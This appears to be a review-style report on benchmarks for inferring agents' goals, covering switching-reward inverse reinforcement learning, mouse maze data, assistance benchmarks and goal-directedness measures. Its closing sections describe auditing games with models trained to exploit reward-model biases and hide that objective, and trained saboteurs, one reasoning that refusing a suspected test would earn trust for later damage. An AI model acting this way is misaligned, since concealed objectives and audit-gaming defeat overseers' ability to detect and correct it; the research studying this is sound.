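The paper states that PRISM has the lowest difference under both intentions, but its own figures show a lower difference for the single-reward version of the linear equations on reaching the corner. PRISM's lead over hierarchical inverse Q-learning is about as large as the variation between the five rounds of cross-validation. The methods with one reward cannot represent giving up as a separate intention, but PRISM's error on it is only about a sixth lower than theirs. The gap is wider at the starting cell, where PRISM's error is 6.0 and theirs is 9.1 to 9.2.

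The EVD also doesn't measure whether PRISM finds the switches at the right time. Sheng and colleagues illustrate the timing with one representative episode, in which the estimated intention changes sharply after repeated barriers. Since the simulator records every switch, they could have scored the timing with change-point detection measures.

An earlier grid by Zhu and colleagues was almost the same, except that each barrier triggered a switch with a fixed probability of 30 per cent. On this grid, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted actions better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. With one setting, the dynamic method estimated the reward for reaching the goal more accurately (an EVD of 2.97 against 5.58), but it estimated the reward for giving up poorly. The simulated agent switched suddenly, as hierarchical inverse Q-learning assumes, just as the weights of Ashwood and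 colleagues' simulated agent drifted in the way their method assumes. Each of the four methods did well on a simulation that matched its own assumptions. A fairer benchmark would run all of them on all four kinds of agent.

### What the mice can show

All four methods have also been applied to the behaviour of mice that moved freely through a labyrinth of 127 places for seven hours in the dark. Thirsty mice could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM reached an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent for the mice's actual moves. The input to PRISM's network at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the published score uses the weights the network produces from that input, PRISM's predictions partly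 depend on the actions being predicted, and the comparison favours PRISM.

Even if a method won a fair comparison here, it would only have shown that it predicts the mice's behaviour better. Nobody knows what a mouse wanted at any moment, so the inferred reward can't be checked against a true one. The reward made from the logarithms of the action probabilities would predict the behaviour as well as any other, but it wouldn't identify any of the mice's goals.

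Predictive accuracy doesn't even show how many goals there are. PRISM's log-likelihood keeps rising with more intentions, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six, and Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home. When Ke and colleagues gave SWIRL a memory of three or four places instead of two, it predicted the mice's behaviour better but divided their walks into almost the same intentions.

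There is some outside evidence that the intentions are real. The periods SWIRL labels as water-seeking usually end with a visit to the water, although its input didn't include the water's location. In a second dataset of mice wandering in an empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with measured dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The correlations for five intentions ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, which is modest support at best.

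Whether goals change suddenly or gradually may depend on the animal's situation. Zhu and colleagues took their better predictions in the labyrinth as a sign that intentions change in steps. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a framework that allows both kinds of change. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives, while the rewards of mice in a labyrinth changed as the mice learned it.

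### The fewest switches

If rewards may change at every step, the ambiguity is worse than before, because a new reward function can explain each step separately. Shehab and colleagues remove some of it by asking for the sequence of rewards with the fewest switches that explains the agent's policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain. It does this by bisection, testing a starting point and then moving halfway back or forward depending on the result.
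2. It records a switch at the start of that stretch.
3. It repeats the search on what comes before, making sure that the new reward fits with the values already computed for the later part.

The algorithm provably finds a sequence of reward functions that explains the policy with the fewest possible switches, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The agent's real goals may have changed more often than that. When several switch times fit equally well, the algorithm reports the earliest, because it extends each stretch as far back as possible.

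The guarantee also requires the exact policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state at every time step. Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm when it has to estimate the policy from trajectories, in a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five switches. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between the inferred stretches and the real ones. It is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

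| Trajectories | Switches found (of 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

Even with 200,000 trajectories, which give an average of about 8,000 visits to each cell at each time step, the algorithm misses about four out of five switches. It misses switches rather than reporting false ones because it allows for error in the estimated policy, and with little data, one reward function can explain a long stretch within that margin of error.

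Pooling trajectories also assumes, as dynamic inverse reinforcement learning does, that the reward changes at the same time step in all of them. An agent that gives up after a random number of barriers violates this assumption, because its switches fall at different times in different episodes. A designer with a simulator, unlike an observer watching a single episode, can supply the exact policy and fix the switch times, so the algorithm is useful for checking how many switches a simulated agent's policy requires.

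## Benchmarks in which the observer must help

In some benchmarks, the observer acts alongside the observed agent, and its score depends on how much it helps. It never has to name the agent's goal. Suppose each end of the T-maze's corridor has a closed gate, and the observer can open either one by walking to it along a parallel corridor. The designer scores the observer by the number of steps it saves the agent.

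This score depends on how often the helper guesses correctly, when it does so, and how steadily it sticks to a guess. Suppose the helper starts level with the junction and takes one step towards its current guess after each of the agent's corridor steps. A helper that follows the last-move rule goes the wrong way a fifth of the time, so in ten steps it moves an average of 6 cells closer to the correct gate. A helper that uses all the evidence moves an average of 8.3 cells closer.

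In Watch-And-Help, an early benchmark of this kind, the helper first watches one demonstration of a simulated person doing a household task. It then helps with the same task in a new environment, aiming to finish as fast as possible. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, describes this as "verifying understanding through collaboration". The helper sees the whole demonstration before acting, so it never has to decide whether it has enough evidence yet. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version, in which the helper has to infer the goal and help within the same episode. The helper may be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go.

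### ColorGrid

*ColorGrid* (2025) adds a goal that changes during the episode. A leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 grid, one square at a time. Blocks of three colours fill a tenth of the squares, with about 34 blocks of each colour. An agent collects a block by stepping on it, and a new block of the same colour appears on a random empty square. At any moment, one colour earns a reward and the other two incur a penalty. The score is the sum of both agents' rewards.

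The leader always knows which colour earns the reward. The follower sees the grid and the leader's movements, but gets no message about the colour or when it changes. To do well, it has to work out the colour from what the leader does and collect other blocks of that colour.

At each step, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the simulator redraws the rewarded colour. One draw in three gives the same colour as before, so the chance of a change is 2/3 × 1/32 = 1/48 per step, or about 2.08 per cent, and a colour lasts 48 steps on average. The paper gives this average as 32 steps, but that is the average time between draws.

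The researchers paired a trained leader, whose policy they kept fixed, with followers that learned from scratch. They trained the followers under three sets of rewards using Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO), a standard reinforcement learning method in which each agent learns separately.

| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
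| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | Collect every block in its path |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | Often collect the right colour, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Collect nothing |

A simple planner beat every trained follower. It waits for the leader to collect a block, then goes to the nearest block of that colour, and switches to blocks of another colour only when the leader does.

The planner's success suggests that inferring the goal in ColorGrid is easy. With 34 blocks of each colour on the grid, the nearest block of the goal colour is typically three or four steps from the leader, so the leader soon reveals a new goal by collecting a block. The goal colour lasts 48 steps on average, so the last colour collected is the current goal more than 90 per cent of the time. A filter that allows for goal switches could detect a switch sooner from the direction in which the leader walks, but it would improve on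 this only slightly.

### Why the trained followers failed

Collecting a block gains the follower points on average only if the probability that its colour is right exceeds 1/5 when the reward is 4, 1/3 when it is 2, and 1/2 when it is 1. A follower that knows nothing about the goal is right a third of the time, so with a reward of 4 it can gain points without inferring anything. With a reward of 1, it loses points on average until it has learned to infer the goal from the leader's behaviour, and the quickest way to stop losing them is to stop collecting. It then gets no more experience from which to learn which blocks to take. A follower that has inferred the colour but never collects a block would get the same score as one that collects nothing because it doesn't know the colour.

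Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers compared switch rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 per step and found no significant difference in reward. A follower using the leader's behaviour to infer the goal should have done much worse at the higher rates. At a rate of 0.25, the colour the leader has just collected is rewarded only about 44 per cent of the time four steps later, when the follower might reach a block of its own. The researchers suggest that the follower may have learned roughly when the colour would change, but the chance of a change is the same at every step, so there is no timing to learn. More probably, the followers made little use of the goal at any switch rate.

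In the second experiment, both agents received the rewarded colour as an input, so neither had to infer it. The reward for a right block was again 1. The researchers varied whether the penalty applied in full from the start or rose gradually from zero early in training, and whether the agents had the extra training task of outputting the rewarded colour.

| Penalty | Extra prediction task | Total reward over 128 steps |
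|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Yes | 48.8 |
| Gradual | No | 32.8 |
| Full from the start | Yes | −0.7 |
| Full from the start | No | −1.0 |

Unless the penalty rose gradually, even fully informed agents learned to avoid all blocks. These agents already had the colour and didn't need to infer it, but the prediction task may have made the network keep it available for choosing actions. The task mattered most when blocks were scarce. With half as many blocks, agents without the task stopped collecting once the penalty began to rise, while agents with it recovered.

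A low score in ColorGrid can therefore come from poor inference, poor exploration or sparse rewards. The team's total score also may not show that the follower is useless. When one agent learned faster than the other, it took the blocks near its partner, and the partner ended up collecting nothing.

The evidence is also limited, because the comparison of the three reward settings used only one random seed for the followers. The planners' scores are averages over 100 seeds, and the results for informed agents are averages over three seeds. The difference between collecting everything and collecting nothing is large and has a simple explanation, but the partial success in the break-even setting might not recur with another seed.

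### Why measure help at all?

An assistant has to act before it is certain, so it must decide when a guess is good enough. A test that only measures whether it can name the goal leaves out that decision. Wrong guesses can be worse than no help. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people steered a robot with various kinds of assistance, and users complained that one system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

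*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid in which a simulated person wants to bring two coloured blocks together, and a helper tries to speed this up by guessing the person's goal. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, provided no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block. A much smaller model, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained to propose goals that explain the person's actions, made the task 24.5 per cent faster.

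An observer can also help more if it considers several possible goals. On the online version of Watch-And-Help, Zhang and colleagues' best model achieved a speedup of 19.1 per cent when it gave several possible goals with probabilities, but only 10.3 per cent when they trained it to give a single goal. Top-1 accuracy would not measure this benefit, because it scores only the most probable goal.

### Separating inference from assistance

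The most direct control is to give the helper the true goal. If it still fails, the problem is not inference. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this control in a Minecraft-like world, where an assistant helps a simulated person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which ColorGrid's method is based on, easily learned to build a house when it knew the plan. When the plan was hidden, the assistant built none of the house on average. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing, like the ColorGrid follower with a reward of 1.

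Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the hidden house plan as a separate task and used its predictions to plan the assistant's actions. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO, which had an extra training signal for placing the right blocks, built 7 per cent. The hidden plan was regular enough for an assistant to infer something useful about it, but PPO had struggled to learn prediction and action together from one noisy reward.

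A second control keeps the helper's way of choosing actions but removes its inference. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested helpers in a building with locked rooms, where an agent needs coloured keys to reach its goal. The main helper estimates how many steps each possible action would save under each goal, then picks the action with the highest average saving, weighted by the goals' probabilities. The control chooses actions the same way but always treats all goals as equally likely. Without help, the agent needed 40 steps on average.

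| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely | 10.1 |
| Commits to a goal after six observed actions | 9.9 |
| Commits once one goal is likely enough | 12.0 |
| Keeps updating its probabilities | 13.7 |

About three quarters of the best helper's savings therefore required no inference, because some doors are worth opening whichever goal the agent has. Committing after six actions was slightly worse than not inferring at all. When the agent acted at random half the time, the best helper saved 67.7 steps and the control saved 65.6, so inference added only about two steps. Reporting only the 67.7 would greatly overstate how well the helper recognised goals.

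Together, the two controls show how much of the possible gain the helper's inference achieves. Suppose a helper saves 10 steps when it treats all goals as equally likely, 14 with its own inferences and 18 with the true goal. Its inference provides (14 − 10) / (18 − 10), or half, of the possible gain. Shen and colleagues don't report a helper with the true goal, so their results don't show how much better than 13.7 a perfect observer could do.

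A designer can also ask the helper to estimate the goal at every step, and score the estimates separately. Zhang and colleagues plot goal accuracy over the course of the task alongside the speedup. In their grid, the untrained models' accuracy stayed very low until near the end, so their guesses were wrong as well as unstable. ColorGrid's prediction task could serve the same purpose if the follower had to predict the colour without receiving it. The three followers in the main comparison trained without this task, so nobody can tell whether the one that collected nothing had worked out the colour.

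Benchmarks for software assistants have also begun to separate these scores. *π-Bench* (2026) gives one score for handling requirements that the user hasn't stated and another for completing the task. An assistant that waits for the user to state every requirement can do badly on the first and well on the second. *GUIDE* (2026) has separate tasks for understanding what a user is doing, inferring what the user intends, and offering help.

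Comparing the team's result with what the leader achieves alone stops the helper from taking credit for the leader's work. It also gives the helper no incentive to obstruct the leader, since that would lower the team's result. Scoring the helper only on its own contribution seems simpler, but Laidlaw and colleagues, who tried this as a training reward, warn that it could be dangerous because an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

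### Goals that change while the helper works

Several benchmarks from late 2026 change the goal partway through a task but announce the change. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) has 40 scenarios in which a robot receives a new instruction, such as a different object to move or a different place to put it. *CIRRA* (2026) introduces a text-based test in which new requests reach a household robot while it is still working on earlier ones. These benchmarks measure how well a robot adapts, but the robot has no hidden goal to infer.

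*DeRail* (2026), which also announces changes to the goal, addresses a problem that affects tests with hidden goals too. When the goal changes, two robots may have made different amounts of progress, so one may have an easier task from then on. One of its benchmarks changes the instruction while each robot is acting and keeps these differences because they are realistic. Another starts every robot from the same physical conditions after the change, so that the results differ only because of how the robots adapt.

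The cooking test by Ghose and colleagues hides the change of recipe from the robot. It reports the accuracy of the robot's recipe guesses separately from the number of extra steps that the cook and robot need. Without mistakes, an episode takes 28.7 steps on average, and a robot that always did the wrong thing could double that. Some of the extra steps come from inferring the new recipe and others from changing plans, but the test counts them together. A designer could separate them by running each episode twice from the same state, announcing the change in one run and hiding it in the other. The additional steps in the hidden run would be due to having to infer the change.

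## Testing whether the observed system has a goal

Nearly every benchmark described so far gives the agent a goal in every episode. These benchmarks test whether an observer can identify the agent's goal, but not whether it can recognise when an agent has none. An observer that always names a goal is therefore never penalised for assuming that one exists.

Suppose a system climbs the stem of the T-maze and then steps left or right at random, with equal probability. An observer that considers only L and R, and assumes a reliability of 0.8, will still pick one of them. After five corridor steps, the system must be at least one cell from the junction, so the observer is at least 80 per cent confident. In 37.5 per cent of episodes, the system is three or five cells away and the observer's confidence is above 98 per cent.

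A designer can expose this by adding episodes in which the agent has no goal and accepting "no goal" as an answer. Suppose half the episodes are aimless and the rest are split evenly between L and R. Three steps to the right have probability 0.512 if the goal is R, 0.008 if it is L and 0.125 if there is none. After seeing those steps, an observer should give R a probability of about 66 per cent and no goal 32 per cent. An observer that assumes there is always a goal would give R 98.5 per cent. The designer should also report how often the observer names a goal in the aimless episodes, because overall accuracy does not separate this error from confusing L with R.

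A system without a goal need not wander randomly. For example, a cleaning robot that turns right whenever it meets a wall would go straight to R in the T-maze.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGregor and Legg, deals with systems of this second kind. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by what it believes and wants. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a goal is the better explanation, because the mechanism is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

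To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues had a triangle follow various paths in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer computes the probability of each path under two families of explanation.

A device chooses its move based only on its last move and the kind of square straight ahead. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, so its rule covers 24 situations. The observer doesn't know the rule and learns it while watching. If a situation has come up n times before and the system made a certain move k of those times, the observer gives that move a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 4). The product of these probabilities over all the moves made is the likelihood of the path if the system is a device.

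An agent wants one of the balloons and is ε-greedy, with an unknown ε. For each balloon, the observer works out the best move from every square and counts how many of the T observed moves were best, T₊. Averaging over all values of ε between 0 and 1 gives, when each square has a single best move,

P(path | goal) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T₊) × 3^(T − T₊)].

Here C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose which T₊ of the T moves were good, and the 3 appears because a mistaken agent chooses among three other moves. The observer averages the result over the four balloons. Agents and devices have equal prior probability, so the probability that the system is an agent is its likelihood as an agent divided by the sum of the two likelihoods.

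The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so lower is better. A difference of 1 means the better explanation has 2.7 times the likelihood of the other, and a difference of 7 means about 1,100 times.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
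| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 with switching |

The circling path is simple to explain as a device's behaviour because the same few situations keep recurring and each gets the same response every time. The slow route to a balloon is nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead there.

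Neither family explains the random path well. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both. The observer still assigns a 92 per cent probability to the system being a device, because it considers only these two families.

### A goal-seeker that looks goalless

On the last path in the table, an observer that assumes a fixed goal finds the device about a trillion times as likely as the agent, because a large part of the path leads the wrong way for any single balloon. If the observer allows the goal to change, it favours the agent by an even larger factor. The path is the same, so the first result came entirely from the assumption of a fixed goal.

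Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, which lets the agent draw a new goal at step t with probability 1 / (t + 1). If w_t(g) is the observer's probability for goal g after it has seen step t, and w₁(g) is the starting probability, then the probability it carries into the next step is

t / (t + 1) × w_t(g) + 1 / (t + 1) × w₁(g).

With a falling switch rate, the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed rate, and the penalty is small if the goal never changes. The probability of keeping the same goal throughout is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1 / (T + 1) after T steps. On the table's scale, that is a penalty of 5.3 after 200 steps, compared with 10.3 for a constant switch rate of 0.05.

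Allowing too much switching causes the opposite error. If an agent in the T-maze redrew its goal before every corridor step, it would step right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, just like the aimless wanderer. An observer that allows such frequent switches can describe any wandering as the pursuit of goals, so the comparison works only if switches are rare.

### Which goals, and which devices?

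The robot that turns right at walls shows that the verdict also depends on what the designer puts in each family. Suppose it starts facing up the stem, takes three steps up and then five to the right. By the formulas above, with L and R as the candidate goals, the likelihood is 1/2,800 for a device and 1/18 for an agent. The observer therefore favours an agent by about 155 to 1, although the robot has no goal. A second identical walk raises the odds for an agent to over 4,000 to 1, because the observer has to learn a separate rule for each situation a device meets, while "it wants R" covers them all.

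If the designer swaps the objects at L and R before the second walk, the robot still turns right. Neither object, as a goal, now explains both walks, and the odds become 130 to 1 in favour of a device. But if the designer had also listed "the right-hand end" as a candidate goal, that goal would fit every step, and the odds would be about 2,700 to 1 in favour of an agent. The same two walks support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the designer lets a place count as a goal.

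One could try to avoid choosing which devices to include by counting every possible computer program as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. But an agent is also a program, so a device could contain a planner, and the two explanations would never differ in length by more than the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Agents would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving agents less weight, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

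*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from such problems that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. But when a benchmark's designer wrote the program that produced the behaviour, they can say whether it contained a goal and a planner. The difficulty remains when the system is a trained network, because nobody wrote its program.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

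*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal-based prediction uses a Boltzmann-rational agent, with the rationality parameter β that best fits the actions. The score is the average log probability of the system's actions under this model, minus their average log probability under random choice.

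Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. The best prediction scores −0.50 and random choice scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because neither behaviour is likely to be an accident.

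The mouse makes the same choice as the agent in the T-maze, so each corridor step adds 0.19 on average to the evidence that the agent wants its goal and isn't walking at random. Each step adds 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, to the evidence for the true goal over the other one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 16 steps when testing whether the agent has a goal and about 4 when testing which goal it has. A benchmark with short episodes may therefore contain enough evidence to tell which goal an agent has, but far too little to tell whether it has one.

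This measure also depends on the designer's choices. If the designer allows goals about the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. If the designer leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead scores a policy by how much more likely it is to be produced by a method that favours goal-directed policies than by one that doesn't.

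A low score on any of these measures may only mean that the system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove ability from the measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the system's abilities − random result).

If an agent picks the right direction 95 per cent of the time in a simple corridor but only 80 per cent of the time in the T-maze, its score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.67.

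In one experiment, language models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, but as often as they liked. A separate test showed how well each model could estimate a height when that was its only task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when only estimating heights. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

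Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, but they were tested in March and April 2025, and labs have since replaced them. The method's main remaining difficulty is that it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short. A model that skimps on measurements could be pursuing such a goal effectively.

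### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and examined its internal representations to find out how well the evidence supports saying that the model pursues a goal. They gave it a text map of a grid and told it to reach the goal square, one move at a time, so the goal was never hidden.

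The model chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent in 15-by-15 grids. It was always right in grids without inner walls, and right 66.6 per cent of the time in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or exchanging the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A system that followed a simple rule such as "prefer moving right" should have done worse after some of these changes.

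A key in the grid did affect the model's behaviour. When the key opened a door on the only route, the model fetched it every time and always reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who saw it pick up the useless key might reasonably conclude that it was trying to get the key.

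The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. The better probe correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares on the map. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was less accurate at identifying walls.

Arghal and colleagues used these reconstructed maps to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it apparently took the grid to look like. On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were best moves on the reconstructed map, which they take as a sign that the model's map was imprecise, not that it lacked a goal. But there are only four moves, and sometimes two are equally good, so some wrong moves would be best moves even on an unrelated map by chance. The reconstructed maps also explained the full set of the model's moves slightly less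 well than the true maps did.

Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had finished its written reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by chance. It predicted the next five moves correctly in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers altered the activity in single layers at the points in the text where the probes read it, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once at certain other points in the text.

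### Audits of models with a hidden objective

A language model can also have an objective that its prompt doesn't mention. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have such an objective and had four teams of researchers try to discover it, a test they called an auditing game. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench*.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in three stages. They trained a language model on invented documents describing about fifty biases, such as higher scores for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then rewarded answers that exploited most of these biases, and finally trained the model not to disclose that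 it was exploiting them.

The second stage left out five biases, and the model exploited those as well. This resembles swapping the toys in the infant experiments, because a model that had only learned a list of habits would not have added new ones. The test is less conclusive than the swap, since the model had read about all the biases in the first stage.

An investigator can easily see the odd habits in the model's answers, but the objective that connects them is much harder to find. After the last stage of training, the model almost never revealed the objective under questioning, even when the program asking the questions already had this information. Marks and colleagues had found two ways round such training. When their model wrote the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases, and when it continued a text about a strangely behaving assistant, 11.4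 per cent did. Both methods failed on the rebuilt model. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but it also appeared in text about chemistry, and they don't know whether it would have helped an investigator find the objective.

Programs can play the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator program that solved it 13 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent when a second program pooled the findings of many runs. The investigator needed to look inside the model and search its training data to succeed. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the figures may be too high.

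Behaviour alone revealed more in *AuditBench*, where the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs by chatting with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with a helper program that generated many varied texts for the model to continue. No tool for looking inside the model did as well. Success depended heavily on which behaviour was hidden. Chatting exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

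That last case shows the advantage of questioning a model over only watching it. Someone who read only ordinary conversations might never see the behaviour. The investigator used a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, and the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff from various companies and compared the replies, which exposed the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one model. In a maze benchmark, only the designer can set up a comparison like this, by swapping objects or moving walls. But a language model can give a false account of itself, which isn't a risk with a maze agent because it gives no account at all.

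*AuditBench* has the flaw described at the start of this section. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The benchmark therefore does not penalise an investigator for suspecting every model or for making wrong guesses alongside a right one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included the missing controls. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. A program held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs examined the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97 per cent likely to be a saboteur and each harmless model less than 50 per cent likely. Coin flips would classify all five correctly one time in 32,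 so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

The program's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but they didn't stand out in the averages because the harmless models often behaved erratically too. Without the harmless models for comparison, a high average might have looked like proof of sabotage.

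### Agents that know someone is watching

Most methods in this report assume that the agent doesn't choose its actions to influence what the observer infers. Research on deceptive planning drops this assumption. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deceiver. The first wants the observer to infer any wrong goal, the second wants the observer to infer one particular wrong goal, and the third wants the observer to consider a true and a false goal equally likely.

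*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) sets out definitions by Masters and Sardina. A step is deceptive if, after it, the observer considers another candidate goal at least as likely as the true one. Every path has a last deceptive point, and near the goal there is a zone where deception no longer helps and the agent should go straight to the goal.

In the T-maze, an agent whose goal is L deceives the observer without taking extra steps while it is on the stem, where both goals are equally likely. It can prolong the deception by walking k cells to the right and coming back, which adds 2k steps. An observer that assumes a fixed goal favours R for nearly all of that time. Once the agent steps left from the junction, the observer favours L, just as it would have without the detour. The detour therefore prolongs the deception without changing the last deceptive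 point, which is the junction either way.

An observer that allows for goal switches recovers sooner. With a switch rate of 0.05, it favours L after the agent takes two steps back, however far to the right the agent had gone. This answer is correct, although the observer wrongly attributes the reversal to a change of goal.

Both observers assume that the agent's steps are not meant to deceive them, as observers in this research usually do. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for example, assumes a passive observer that expects agents to take the best path. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers an observer that can interfere, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers one that can learn.

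An observer that suspects deception can still use Bayes' rule, but it has to change its model of the agent, because a step that is easy to fake is weak evidence of the goal. Suppose honest agents take their first corridor step towards their goal with probability 0.8, and a share d of agents are deceivers, which step away from their goal with the same probability. A first step to the right then has probability 0.8 − 0.6d if the goal is R and 0.2 + 0.6d if it is L. With no deceivers, the step multiplies the odds for R by 4. If a quarter of the agents are deceivers, it multiplies them by only 1.9, and if half are, it leaves them unchanged.

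A deceiver in a maze must eventually go to its goal, and those last steps are hard to fake. A language model doesn't have to act on its goal during an audit, and can behave well throughout if it expects a better opportunity later. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained refused an unauthorised request to release another AI model. In its written reasoning, it noted that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom to do damage afterwards. An observer who saw only the refusal would have taken it as evidence of good intentions. The researchers hadn't trained this model to hide its motives, so the auditor could read them in the transcript.
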